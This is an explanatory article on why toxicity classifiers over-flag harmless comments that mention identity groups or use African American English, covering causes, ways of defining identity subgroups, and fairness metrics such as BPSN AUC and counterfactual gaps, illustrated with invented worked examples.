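# Debiasing toxicity classifiers that over-flag identity terms: how the methods compare

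## Why toxicity classifiers flag harmless mentions of identity

A toxicity classifier is a model that scores how likely a comment is to be toxic, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough that it would probably drive somebody out of the discussion. Most research uses this definition, though datasets apply it differently. News sites and social platforms use the scores to remove comments, rank them lower or decide which ones a moderator sees first. The best-known toxicity classifier is Perspective API, from Google's Jigsaw unit, which will shut down after December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

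In the late 2010s researchers noticed that toxicity classifiers gave high scores to harmless sentences about certain groups. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Perot and colleagues, 2018) describes a classifier that rated "Some people are gay" 98% likely to be toxic and "Some people are straight" 2%. In slides from Jigsaw, hosted by Data Council, an early model scored an announcement that a gay and lesbian film festival starts today at 0.82 and a dictionary-style definition of a Muslim at 0.46. Words like "gay", "Muslim" and "white" are identity terms, which name a social group and are not themselves slurs. Classifiers can also over-flag harmless text in African American English (AAE), a variety of English with its own grammar and vocabulary, and the mock rudeness of some queer communities, according to *Recourse for Reclamation* (2024).

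The fault persists in newer models. In *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, Surana (2026) trained a more modern language model on news comments and got an overall error rate of about 5%. The error rate was about 20 percentage points higher on comments that mention white people than on comments that mention no group.

### From labelled comments to a decision

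A toxicity classifier learns from comments that people have already judged. Dixon and colleagues used 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) released Civil Comments, a dataset of 1.8 million comments from online forums that much of the later work uses. Raters scored every comment for toxicity and, for 450,000 of them, also marked which groups the comment mentions.

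During training, the model scores each comment, and a formula called the loss converts the gap between the score and the comment's label into a penalty. An optimisation procedure then adjusts the model's internal weights to reduce the penalty, usually going through the whole collection more than once. The procedure aims to minimise the average penalty across all comments, with no separate term for any group.

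The classifier outputs a score, and a platform must pick a threshold, say 0.5, to turn that score into a decision. It flags every comment that scores above the threshold. Each comment then falls into one of four categories: toxic and flagged, toxic and not flagged, harmless and flagged, or harmless and not flagged. The table below covers an invented batch of 1,000 comments, 80 of them toxic, with a separate row for comments that contain the word "gay".

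| Comments | Toxic, flagged | Toxic, missed | Harmless, flagged | Harmless, left alone | FPR | FNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contain "gay" | 25 | 3 | 18 | 54 | 25% | 11% |
| All others | 35 | 17 | 28 | 820 | 3% | 33% |
| Total | 60 | 20 | 46 | 874 | 5% | 25% |

The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless comments that the classifier flags, here 46 of 920. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of toxic comments that it misses, here 20 of 80. Overall, the classifier labels 934 of 1,000 comments correctly, only 14 more than a program that never flagged anything would.

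The totals also don't show how the two rows differ. Researchers call the property used to sort the comments the attribute, which here is containing the word "gay". Comments with the attribute are the subgroup, and the rest are the background. In this batch, the classifier flags one in four harmless subgroup comments and one in thirty harmless background comments, a difference called over-flagging. The subgroup's FNR is lower than the background's because a classifier that raises a comment's toxicity score for containing a word also catches more of the real abuse that contains it.

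Raising the threshold lowers the FPR and raises the FNR, so any comparison at one threshold depends partly on which threshold was chosen. AUC avoids this problem by measuring the probability that a randomly drawn toxic comment scores higher than a randomly drawn harmless one. Suppose three toxic comments score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two harmless ones score 0.6 and 0.1. The toxic comment scores higher in five of the six possible pairs (all except 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random scoring would give an AUC of about 0.5, and an AUC of 1.0 means that some threshold separates toxic from harmless comments perfectly.

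### How a word becomes evidence

Borkan and colleagues report that 8.00% of all comments in Civil Comments are toxic. The share is 28.38% among comments that mention homosexuality, 22.77% among those that mention heterosexuality, and 15.03% among those that mention men. Raters, rather than a word list, decided what counted as a mention. Since the rate is also high for heterosexuality, the figures don't simply reflect which groups people attack. Perhaps commenters who bring up sexual orientation are often already arguing.

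Now imagine a model that can see only one thing about a comment, whether it mentions homosexuality. If a share *q* of such comments is toxic and the model gives them all the score *p*, the usual loss, cross-entropy, averages

−[*q* log *p* + (1 − *q*) log(1 − *p*)],

which is smallest when *p* equals *q*. The best score is therefore about 0.28 for comments with the mention, against 0.08 for comments in general. Using the mention lowers the average loss, so training uses it.

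A real model also uses the other words in a comment. A 28.38% chance corresponds to odds of about 0.40 to 1, and an 8.00% chance to odds of about 0.087 to 1, so a mention of homosexuality multiplies the odds of toxicity by roughly 4.6. A mention of men multiplies them by about 2. If each word contributes independently, as in the simplest classifiers, a harmless but grumpy comment whose other words would put it at 20% rises to 53% with a mention of homosexuality and 34% with a mention of men. A platform with a threshold of 0.5 would flag only the comment that mentions homosexuality.

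This arithmetic explains the direction of the error but not its size. Nearly 72% of the Civil Comments that mention homosexuality are harmless, so that figure, used correctly, cannot produce 98%. The early models learned from Wikipedia comments, where the skew was worse. Dixon and colleagues found "gay" in 3% of toxic comments and only 0.5% of comments overall. About 9.6% of their test comments were toxic. If the same was true of the training comments, Bayes' rule gives 0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005, so roughly 58% of comments containing "gay" were toxic. The same calculation gives about 12% for "white".

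The problem was worse for short comments. Toxic comments on Wikipedia tended to be short, and the skew of identity terms toward toxic comments was strongest among short ones. A four-word sentence containing "gay" therefore resembles the insults in the training data in both length and vocabulary, and it has almost no other words to lower its score.

### Where the association comes from

Toxicity classifiers flag harmless mentions of identity partly because of how researchers collect comments. Abuse is rare, making up between 0.1% and 3% of tweets by an estimate that Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019) cite in *Detection of Abusive Language*. A random sample would be mostly harmless posts, so researchers look for abuse using search words or topics known to attract it. In one dataset that Wiegand and colleagues examined, almost 80% of the 256 mentions of "Jew" were in abusive posts.

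Wiegand and colleagues' clearest example is about football. They trained a classifier on a widely used Twitter dataset that contains many sexist posts about women as football commentators, then ran it on 500 new tweets that mentioned football or sport. It flagged 70% of them, though at most 5% were abusive. A lopsided sample is enough to make a classifier associate a harmless topic with abuse, even if nobody is prejudiced against that topic. Better sampling would not remove the whole association between identity terms and abuse, however, because some groups do attract more abuse online and a representative sample would reflect that.

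People then label the collected comments, and they disagree. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (Garg, Masud and colleagues, 2022), a survey, describes a comparison in which amateur raters called posts toxic more often than experts did. Majority voting hides such disagreement, because a comment that two out of five raters find hateful enters the training set labelled as harmless. If raters are more likely to call a comment toxic when it mentions a particular group or is written in AAE, the classifier learns to do the same. *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark that includes a version of Civil Comments with at least ten raters per comment, raises the possibility that raters disagree more about some groups than about others. Label noise would then explain part of a classifier's extra error on those groups.

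The remaining cause is the training itself. Borkan and colleagues observe that unconstrained machine learning systems often learn the simplest associations that predict the labels, and the presence of one word is among the simplest. Dixon and colleagues' networks could take context into account, but they had seen too few harmless uses of "gay" for that ability to matter. Without such examples, a model that ignores context makes no mistakes in training, so training does not correct it. Larger models reduce the problem but do not eliminate it. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity*, found that larger language models flagged fewer harmless comments than smaller ones, but that the mistakes of GPT-4 Turbo, one of the stronger models they tested, were more closely tied to particular topics.

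The causes are hard to distinguish in practice because they all produce high scores on harmless sentences, but they need different fixes. Adding more harmless examples will correct an unbalanced sample but do little about biased labels.

### Why removing the association can cost accuracy

Over-flagging harms people who mention their own identity or write in their own dialect, because their posts get removed or pushed down the page. Members of the same groups are often also harmed by abuse that classifiers miss. Yin and Zubiaga (2021) point out in *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* that a hateful post has already done damage by the time somebody takes it down.

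The harm from a biased score also depends on how a site uses it. Dixon and colleagues give the example of a site that removes every comment above a threshold, which makes it hard to discuss any subject where the word "gay" naturally comes up. If moderators instead read every comment before publication, starting with the highest scores, comments containing the word may appear sooner than others.

It would be convenient if the association were simply false. In the data, it is true. A test comment from Civil Comments that mentions homosexuality really is more likely than average to be toxic, because the test set comes from the same place as the training set and inherits the same skew. A classifier that ignores the mention throws away information, and its test score can fall. When Wiegand and colleagues deleted 25 innocent topic words such as "announcer" and "football" from the Twitter dataset,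 the classifier's F1 score dropped from 80.49 to 74.72. (F1 combines the share of flagged posts that are abusive with the share of abusive posts that the classifier flags.)

Surana's experiment on Civil Comments shows the same tradeoff. Reweighting, which makes comments from rare groups count for more during training, lowered the overall AUC from 0.940 with ordinary training to 0.926. It reduced over-flagging, as the AUC for separating harmless comments about white people from toxic comments that mention no group rose from 0.780 to 0.884. But the model got worse at catching abuse, and the AUC for separating toxic comments about white people from harmless comments that mention no group fell from 0.948 to 0.830. Only 276 test comments mentioned white people, but the direction was the same for every group with enough comments to measure. Reweighting mostly lowered the scores of whole groups,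 and within each group the model was no better than before at telling toxic comments from harmless ones.

*WILDS* reports a comparable pair of results, although they bear less directly on over-flagging. Ordinary training reached 92.2% accuracy on average and 56.0% on the worst-served group of comments. A method that concentrates on whichever group has the highest loss reached 89.9% and 70.0%. The groups separate toxic from harmless comments, and ordinary training did badly on the toxic ones, correctly classifying only 57.4% of those that mention smaller religions. Much of the second method's improvement was therefore in detecting abuse.

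The lost accuracy was often not useful. Yin and Zubiaga review studies in which hate speech classifiers lost around 30 points of F1 when researchers tested them on a different dataset, which suggests that a good part of the original score came from quirks of the original dataset. A classifier that stops treating "football" as a sign of sexism may score lower on its original dataset without becoming less useful to a platform.

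Identity terms are harder because the word sometimes does affect whether a sentence is toxic. Garg, Perot and colleagues give the example of "That's so gay" and "That's so straight". People use the first as an insult but hardly ever the second, so a classifier that treats the two words as interchangeable will get one of the sentences wrong. If a model scores lower on the usual test set, it may have stopped relying on a quirk of the data or stopped recognising abuse, and a researcher can't tell which from the score alone.

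Attempts to break the association during training fall into two groups. Data-side methods add, remove, reweight, edit or relabel training texts. Objective-side methods leave the training data unchanged and modify the loss or the training procedure.

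## What counts as the identity attribute

Before reducing over-flagging, researchers have to decide which comments belong to an identity subgroup. They do this in at least five ways, and often use the same name for the different subgroups that result. For example, a comment may count as "Black" because it contains a word from a list, human raters say it refers to Black people, it attacks Black people, a model classifies its wording as African American English (AAE), or a Black person wrote it. Each definition selects different comments, so a method can help one subgroup and do nothing for another with the same name.

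### What a comment mentions

Searching for words is the easiest option. It works perfectly on sentences that researchers build themselves, such as the templates that Dixon and colleagues filled with 50 identity terms, because the attribute is whatever word they inserted. It is less reliable on real comments. Klu and Sethi (2023), in *TIDE*, compiled 15,123 identity terms, including variants, and checked several ways of searching for them against raters' labels for Civil Comments. Substring matching, which finds a term even inside a longer word, produced 24,665 false matches for race, nationality or ethnicity and missed only 10 mentions. Matching whole words cut the false matches to 4,523. Some false matches come from words with two meanings, such as "black", which may describe a person or a car. A filter that kept only terms describing people lowered the false matches to 2,764 but missed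 586 mentions.

For religion, by contrast, whole-word matching missed 804 mentions and made only 206 false matches, perhaps because people often refer to a religion through its buildings, clergy or holidays. Klu and Sethi also noticed comments that the raters had labelled wrongly, so the word list does not explain every disagreement.

A word list suits the narrow aim of stopping the classifier from reacting to the word itself. The researcher knows which word put the comment in the subgroup and can swap it for another to see whether the score changes. Jin, Wanner and Koya (2024) explain in *Disentangling Hate Across Target Identities* that comparing ordinary posts is a poor substitute, because posts about different groups also differ in topic, style and vocabulary, so a gap in scores may have little to do with the identity term. They took 333 templates from HateCheck, a collection of test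 sentences for hate speech classifiers, and filled each one with the names of seven groups in turn, so that any difference in score within a set of seven must come from the name. But a test like this covers only the groups that someone has listed, and its sentences are short and rather artificial.

Human raters can recognise a group that the comment never names. For Civil Comments, Borkan and colleagues asked raters questions such as which genders or races a comment references, with a list of options to choose from. Raters could pick out "same-sex marriage" and "people who do not believe in any god", which a search for identity terms would miss. This definition fits better than the word list if a platform wants people to be able to discuss a group, in whatever words they use, without having their comments removed.

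Identity labels from human raters also have gaps. The Civil Comments options cover gender, sexual orientation, religion, race or ethnicity, and disability, but not immigrants or nationality. Models trained on earlier labels selected some of the comments that raters labelled for identity, so that raters would see identity content often. The labelled comments are therefore not a random sample and probably under-represent the indirect references that the earlier models failed to recognise.

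Raters also disagree about which words refer to a group. Klu and Sethi had at least five people mark the identity terms in each of 337 comments and say what kind of identity each term expressed. Agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.40, where 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.76 when software highlighted likely terms in advance. Some of that improvement may come from raters accepting the software's suggestions, which would make the human labels more like the word list they are supposed to improve on.

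### Whom a comment attacks

Hate speech datasets often record a post's target, which in the strict sense is the group that the post attacks. This definition suits the aim of protecting every group equally well from abuse, but it is useless for studying over-flagging. A post that attacks a group is toxic almost by definition, so the subgroup contains no harmless posts, which leaves the FPR undefined and only the FNR measurable.

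Many studies use the word "target" more loosely. In *Fairness-Aware Multi-Group Target Detection in Online Discussion*, Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease (2026) adopt the definition "directed at or about" a group. They use two datasets, Measuring Hate Speech and HateXplain, that label targets on harmless posts as well as toxic ones. One harmless post in Measuring Hate Speech says that women and non-white people are at a disadvantage in most hiring. Annotators marked its racial targets as Asian, Black, Latinx, Middle Eastern, Native American and Pacific Islander people. A substring search for "white" would match "non-white" and label the post as targeting white people, the only racial group on the form that the annotators did not mark.

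In *Hate Speech Detection with Generalizable Target-aware Fairness*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) go further and call any group that a post discusses its target. They use the identity labels from Civil Comments for one of their two datasets, so "target" there means the same as "mention" in other papers. Other datasets record targets differently. In a short survey, Jin and colleagues describe one that sorts targets only into "individual", "group" and "other", while HateXplain distinguishes 18 groups. Gupta and colleagues add that many datasets allow only one target per post, which would force an annotator to choose one group for the comment about hiring.

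### How a comment is written, and by whom

A classifier can also over-flag comments because of their dialect, even when they mention no group. *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (Zhou et al., 2021) identified dialect with a statistical model that other researchers had trained on 60 million tweets. The model estimates the probability that a tweet is in African American English (AAE), white-aligned English, a Hispanic variety or something else. Zhou and colleagues sometimes used the probability itself and sometimes assigned the tweet to its most probable dialect. These are different attributes, because a tweet with a 40% probability of AAE and 20% for each alternative counts fully as AAE under the second rule.

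Estimated dialect suits the aim of not penalising a way of writing. It is a less reliable guide to an author's race, because Black authors often write in other varieties of English and plenty of people who are not Black borrow words from AAE. The estimate also depends on the same words that the toxicity classifier uses, so an unusual word can cause errors in both models.

If the aim is to treat users equally, the attribute has to describe the author. The most direct method is to ask authors about themselves, but toxicity datasets rarely include their answers. Huang, Xing and colleagues (2020) report in *Multilingual Twitter Corpus and Baselines for Evaluating Demographic Bias* that the widely used Wikipedia comments include demographic information only about the annotators. They built a corpus of tweets in five languages and inferred each author's age, race and gender from the profile photo,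 using a commercial face analysis service called Face++. They deliberately did not use the tweets to infer these attributes. If researchers sort authors by their writing, the groups' writing will necessarily differ, and a difference in the classifier's errors may only reflect the sorting method.

To check the labels, Huang and colleagues had annotators look at 50 users in each language. The service's labels matched the annotators' for 82.8% of ages, 88.4% of races and 94.4% of genders, though the match for race was only 78% among Portuguese-language users. The annotators also judged from photos, so these percentages measure agreement about how a person looks. For the experiments, they then merged race into white and non-white. A classifier could treat the non-white group fairly on average while over-flagging Black authors, if it made fewer mistakes on Asian and Latino authors.

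Inferring an author's race from photos can give different results from inferring it from text. In the English tweets, the n-word was more strongly associated with authors whom the software classed as white from their photos. Huang and colleagues note that an earlier study that inferred race from the text found the opposite. Either method could be wrong, and a result about "Black authors" from one can't be assumed to hold for the other.

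### Choices within a definition

Two studies that both use word lists may still disagree about which words belong on them. Zhou and colleagues divided their list into three categories and acknowledged that the division is subjective:

- non-offensive mentions of minority identities, such as "gay", "female" and "Muslim", which they found with 26 search patterns
- possibly offensive mentions, which include slurs, outdated terms and reclaimed slurs such as "queer"
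- swear words that refer to no group

Before any debiasing, their classifier's false positive rate was 10.24% on tweets with non-offensive identity mentions, 85.71% on tweets with possibly offensive identity mentions and 64.72% on tweets with swear words. Pooling all three into one "identity and offensive terms" attribute would mostly measure how the classifier handles swearing, because 3,236 test tweets contained swear words and only about 600 contained non-offensive identity mentions. The 85.71% is also imprecise, because the reported scores imply that only about 14 of the 553 tweets in that category were labelled non-toxic, of which the classifier flagged 12.

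*Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) leaves out slurs because a slur can reasonably count as evidence of toxicity, so a classifier that reacts to one is not necessarily biased. That is sensible for a study of neutral identity terms, but it also removes reclaimed uses of slurs, which classifiers are known to over-flag. The study also drops comments that name more than one group, such as those comparing Christians with Muslims. This makes it clear which group each comment belongs to, but it excludes a common kind of argument.

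Studies also differ on whether majority groups count. Zhou and colleagues' identity categories cover only minorities. Dixon and colleagues' templates include "white", "straight" and "male" alongside "gay" and "Muslim", and the Civil Comments raters could choose heterosexual, white and male. A study that tests whether a classifier treats gay people worse than straight people needs to include both terms and keep them separate, because combining them into a single "identity" group would hide the difference.

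When human raters label identities, researchers must decide how many raters have to agree. *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset* (2023) explains that each identity score in Civil Comments is the fraction of a comment's raters who selected that identity. Klu and Sethi kept labels above 0.5, while *Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026) counts a comment as mentioning an identity if at least one of 24 scores reaches 0.5. A comment on which the raters split evenly is therefore in the subgroup for *Fisher-Glass Learning* but not for Klu and Sethi. A high cut-off favours explicit mentions, which most people notice, and so brings the subgroup closer to what a word list would find.

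Researchers then merge or drop groups, usually because some are small. *WILDS* reduces the Civil Comments options to eight: male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and white. Comments about Jewish people no longer form a separate group. *Investigating Bias In Automatic Toxic Comment Detection* (2021) reports that a public competition on the same data included only the nine identities with more than 500 test examples in its bias score. The nine included Jewish and psychiatric illness but not transgender, so an entrant's model could flag every comment about transgender people as toxic without affecting its bias score.

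The coarsest identity attribute is a single yes-or-no label. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) describes a version of Civil Comments in which mentioning any of the eight identities counts as a yes. That covers 108,121 of the 269,038 training comments, of which 16.4% are toxic, compared with 7.9% of the others. The 16.4% averages over groups with very different rates, since comments that mention homosexuality are toxic nearly twice as often as those that mention men. A method that uses only the pooled attribute will correct for the average association, so it will correct too little for some groups and too much for others.

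Pooling also hides differences in false positive rates. In *Fisher-Glass Learning*, a classifier wrongly flagged 39.9% of the harmless comments that mention Muslims and 56.0% of those that mention Black people.

Splitting groups more finely also makes worst-group accuracy harder to interpret. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) compares the usual 16 Civil Comments groups, which combine eight identities with two toxicity labels, with a set of 72 that adds every pair of identities, such as harmless comments that mention both women and Black people. Every method had lower worst-group accuracy with the 72 groups. It could not have risen, because the 72 groups include the original 16, and small groups give noisier estimates, which tends to lower the minimum further. The finer division may still reveal a real failure on comments about Black women, but lower worst-group accuracy is not enough to establish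 that.

### A worked example

The eight comments below and the classifier's decisions are invented, and all the comments are harmless. The group is Black people. The word list contains only "black", and capitalization doesn't affect matching.

| Comment | Contains "black" | Raters say it refers to Black people | Estimated to be AAE | Black author | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. They parked a black car outside. | Yes | No | No | No | No |
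| 2. Black voters turned out early this year. | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| 3. Our Juneteenth parade starts at noon. | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| 4. He be working late on Tuesdays. | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 5. We finna watch the game. | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| 6. Two Black nurses run the clinic. | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| 7. The library closes at six today. | No | No | No | Yes | No |
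| 8. Redlining kept families here from buying homes. | No | Yes | No | No | No |

(In AAE, "be working" means that he usually works late, and "finna" means "about to". Juneteenth commemorates the end of slavery in the United States, and redlining was the practice of refusing mortgages in Black neighbourhoods.)

Because all eight comments are harmless, each FPR is simply the share of the group, or of the background, that the classifier flags.

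| Definition of the group | Comments in group | Flagged | FPR | Background FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contains "black" | 3 | 2 | 67% | 40% |
| Raters say it refers to Black people | 4 | 2 | 50% | 50% |
| Attacks Black people | 0 | 0 | undefined | 50% |
| Estimated to be AAE | 2 | 2 | 100% | 33% |
| Black author | 3 | 1 | 33% | 60% |

The classifier makes the same decisions in every row, but it over-flags the group defined by the word list, treats the group defined by the raters' labels the same as the background, and flags comments by Black people less often than comments by everyone else. Changing the details of a definition also changes the numbers. If fewer than half of the raters recognised the references in comments 3 and 8, a cut-off of 0.5 would leave only comments 2 and 6 in the raters' group, and the group's FPR would rise from 50% to 100%.

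Suppose a debiasing method stops the classifier from reacting to the word "Black", so that it no longer flags comments 2 and 6. The FPR falls to zero for the word list and the raters' labels, but stays at 100% for AAE and 33% for Black authors. Whether the method "removed bias against Black people" therefore depends on which row the researcher reports.

### Using one definition throughout

A fair comparison requires the same identity attribute in training, model selection and testing for every method. A method that reweights comments about a group needs those comments labeled in the training data. The need for labels in model selection is easier to overlook. Researchers usually train many versions of a model with different settings and keep the one that does best on a separate validation set. If "best" means the highest accuracy on the worst-served group, the validation set needs group labels,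 even when the method is described as not needing them.

Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 combinations of settings for each of seven training methods on four datasets, including Civil Comments. When they chose models by average accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy, the average worst-group score fell by 10.4 to 24.4 points, depending on the method. A debiasing method's advantage of a few points could therefore come entirely from better labels during model selection.

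Studies on Civil Comments often train with one identity attribute and test with another. *Spread Spurious Attribute* (2022) trains with "any identity" against "no identity" and tests on eight separate identities. *Sufficient Invariant Learning for Distribution Shift* (2022) trains on groups defined by mentions of Black people alone, then selects and tests its models on all 16 groups. *Understanding Domain Generalization* (2024) also forms its four groups from mentions of Black people alone, so its worst-group scores are not comparable with scores from all 16 groups. These choices can have practical reasons, such as comments that belong to several groups at once. But if a model trained with the Black attribute does badly on comments about smaller religions, that is weak evidence of how the method would have done with labels for those religions.

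A shortage of labels can also cause a mismatch. Only about a quarter of Civil Comments has identity labels from raters, so a researcher who wants to train on all of it might use a word list for the training data and keep the raters' labels for testing. The test data would then mark "same-sex marriage" as an identity mention, but the training data would not.

In one setting, Chen and colleagues deliberately trained and tested on different identity groups to see whether debiasing carries over to groups that a method has never seen. They trained on comments about seven groups, including women, Christians and Black people, and tested on comments about Muslims and white people. Every method faced the same split, which keeps the comparison fair. In a more ordinary setting, Wang and colleagues hold the definition fixed by using the same identity vocabulary for every method, and they train all the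 debiased versions of a given model on the same number of examples. Both studies therefore at least compare methods on the same comments.

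## How bias against identity terms is measured

After choosing subgroups, researchers must decide what to compare. If a platform removes a harmless post about Muslims, the person who wrote it might complain that harmless posts about Muslims are removed more often than other harmless posts, that the same post about Christians would have been left up, or that the classifier was reacting to the word "Muslim". Testing each complaint requires a different measure, and a classifier can do well on one measure and badly on another.

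### Gaps in error rates

The simplest measures count mistakes. Dixon and colleagues defined the false positive equality difference as

Σ |FPR − FPRₜ|,

where FPR is the false positive rate on the whole test set, FPRₜ is the rate on texts that contain the term *t*, and the sum runs over all the terms on a list. Zero means that harmless texts have the same chance of being flagged whichever term they contain. The false negative equality difference does the same with FNR, and captures the complaint that the classifier misses more of the abuse that mentions certain groups. Both need a threshold, and Dixon and colleagues used the one at which FPR and FNR were equal on ordinary comments.

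Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues instead measure how far each group's FPR is from the average of the groups' FPRs. Suppose the overall FPR is 5%, the FPR for "Muslim" is 20% and the FPR for "Christian" is 6%. Dixon and colleagues' formula gives 15 + 1 = 16 points. The average of the two groups' FPRs is 13%, and each is 7 points from it, so Wang and colleagues' formula gives 7 + 7 = 14 points.

Those results are close, but they would diverge if the FPR for "Christian" also rose to 20% while the overall rate stayed near 5%. Dixon and colleagues' measure would rise to 30 points. Wang and colleagues' would fall to zero because it compares groups only with each other, so it cannot detect a classifier that over-flags every religion equally. The choice of measure matters less on template sentences, where every text contains a term and each term appears equally often. The overall rate is then the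 average of the group rates, and the two formulas agree.

Both formulas ignore direction, so a term that the classifier flags too rarely adds as much as one that it flags too often. Both totals also grow with the number of groups. If every term is 2 points off, two terms give a total of 4 points and fifty give 100. Czarnowska, Vyas and Shah (2021), in *Quantifying Social Biases in NLP*, argue that a bias measure should not depend on how many groups a study includes, and they divide the sum by that number. Without this step, the totals are hard to interpret. Dixon and colleagues report 74.13 for their ordinary classifier, which is too large to be the sum of one model's gaps over about 50 terms if the rates are written as fractions. The average gap per term is about 1.5 percentage points if the total is in percentage points, or about 15 if it sums fractions across the ten copies of the model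 that they trained.

Averaging across groups can hide poor treatment of one group when many others are treated well. Czarnowska and colleagues recommend reporting every group separately where possible. They also warn against dividing one group's error rate by another's unless the study gives both rates, since a ratio of 2 could mean 40% against 20% or 0.2% against 0.1%.

The FPR gap also depends on which harmless comments are in the test set. *Putting Fairness Principles into Practice* (2019) says that researchers have a lot of leeway in how they sample or generate the test data. A group's FPR may therefore partly reflect the topics of the sampled comments. The paper compares FPRs because they reflect what users experience, unlike calibration, which means that, for example, 70% of the comments scored at 0.7 are toxic.

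### Measures based on ranking

Platforms choose different thresholds, and some only use the scores to sort comments. Borkan and colleagues therefore proposed five measures that depend only on the order of the scores. Suppose a classifier gives twelve comments these scores:

| | Harmless comments | Toxic comments |
|---|---|---|
| Background | 0.10, 0.20, 0.40 | 0.50, 0.70, 0.90 |
| Subgroup | 0.30, 0.60, 0.65 | 0.75, 0.80, 0.95 |

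Three of the measures are AUCs that differ in where the toxic and harmless comments come from. In their names, "positive" means toxic and "negative" means harmless. BPSN, for example, stands for "background positive, subgroup negative".

| Measure | Comments compared | Value here | Perfect value | Complaint it captures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | Toxic subgroup, harmless subgroup | 9/9 = 1.00 | 1 | The classifier can't tell abuse from ordinary talk about us. |
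| BPSN AUC | Toxic background, harmless subgroup | 7/9 = 0.78 | 1 | Our harmless comments rank above real abuse. |
| BNSP AUC | Toxic subgroup, harmless background | 9/9 = 1.00 | 1 | Abuse that mentions us ranks below harmless comments. |
| Negative average equality gap | Harmless subgroup, harmless background | 0.5 − 1/9 = 0.39 | 0 | Our harmless comments score higher than other harmless comments. |
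| Positive average equality gap | Toxic subgroup, toxic background | 0.5 − 2/9 = 0.28 | 0 | If below zero: abuse that mentions us scores lower than other abuse. |

The BPSN AUC is below 1 because the toxic background comment at 0.50 scores lower than the harmless subgroup comments at 0.60 and 0.65. Any threshold low enough to flag all the toxic background comments also flags some harmless subgroup ones.

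The average equality gap is ½ minus the probability that a random background comment scores higher than a random subgroup comment with the same label. It runs from −0.5 to 0.5, and a positive value means the subgroup tends to score higher. Among the nine pairs of harmless comments above, the background comment scores higher in only one (0.40 against 0.30), so the gap is ½ − 1/9, or about 0.39. The name comes from an equivalent calculation, which compares the share of each group that the classifier flags at every possible threshold and averages the difference.

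Subgroup AUC is not enough on its own, as the example's perfect score shows. Garg, Masud and colleagues point out in their survey that a classifier can give harmless mentions of a group high scores and keep a high subgroup AUC, as long as toxic mentions score even higher. For example, Borkan and colleagues report that an early version of Perspective API had a subgroup AUC of 0.98 but a BPSN AUC of 0.43 on template sentences containing "homosexual". The low BPSN AUC means that a harmless sentence with the word scored higher than a toxic sentence about another group more often than not.

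In a later version, the BPSN AUC for "homosexual" was 0.91, but the negative average equality gap had only fallen from 0.50 to 0.45. Harmless sentences with the word now rarely outranked toxic ones, but they still scored higher than other harmless sentences about 95% of the time. Whether this difference matters depends on its size, which the average equality gap does not measure. As Czarnowska and colleagues note, the metric reflects how likely one group is to score higher, not by how much. If every harmless comment without the word scored 0.10 and every harmless comment with it scored 0.11, the gap would be 0.5, the worst possible value, even though no user would notice the difference.

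All five measures can also miss a difference in spread between subgroup and background scores. Borkan and colleagues constructed a case in which the subgroup's scores had the same centre as the background's but varied more. The AUCs were all 1.0 and the average equality gaps were within 0.02 of zero. A threshold just above the highest harmless background score would still have flagged some harmless subgroup comments but no harmless background ones.

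Ranking measures need no threshold because they only compare the scores of two comments at a time. They also don't depend on how much of a subgroup's content is toxic, since each comparison draws one comment from each of two fixed sets. (Pinned AUC, an earlier measure by Dixon and colleagues, does depend on it.) But a platform that removes comments automatically has to pick a threshold, and different thresholds can produce very different outcomes from the same scores. In the example, a threshold of 0.55 flags two of the three harmless subgroup comments and none of the harmless background ones, an FPR gap of 67 points. A threshold of 0.72 flags no harmless comments, so the FPR gap is zero, but it misses two of the three toxic background comments and none of the toxic subgroup ones.

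Borkan and colleagues prove that a perfect average equality gap of zero guarantees equal rates at some threshold, but that may not be the threshold a platform uses. Czarnowska and colleagues suggest reporting at least one measure based on decisions and one based on scores.

The public competition on Civil Comments combined the AUCs into a single number. Garg, Masud and colleagues give the formula: a quarter of the score is the overall AUC, and each of the other three quarters is an average of one bias AUC across the groups. The average is a power mean,

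(average of *m*ᵖ)^(1/*p*),

where *m* is a group's AUC. A negative *p* gives the worst groups more weight. With *p* = −5, AUCs of 0.9 and 0.6 average to 0.67 instead of 0.75. The result is convenient for ranking entries, but it can't tell a reader which group did badly or whether the problem was false positives or missed abuse.

### Swapping the identity term

To test the complaint that the same post about Christians would have stayed up, a researcher can change the word and run the classifier again. Garg, Perot and colleagues define the counterfactual gap of a text *x* as the average of

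|*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′)|

over its swapped versions *x*′, where *f* is the classifier's score. The gap for a test set is the average over all texts that contain a term to swap. Zero means that no swap changes any score.

Their ordinary classifier scored "Some people are gay" at 0.98 and "Some people are straight" at 0.02. With "Jewish", "Muslim" and "Christian", the scores were 0.28, 0.46 and 0.04. The scores after the four swaps differ from 0.98 by 0.96, 0.70, 0.52 and 0.94, so the gap for "Some people are gay" is their average, 0.78. The gap for "Some people are straight" is 0.42. On short harmless comments from a real forum, with a longer list of terms, the classifier's average gap was 0.14.

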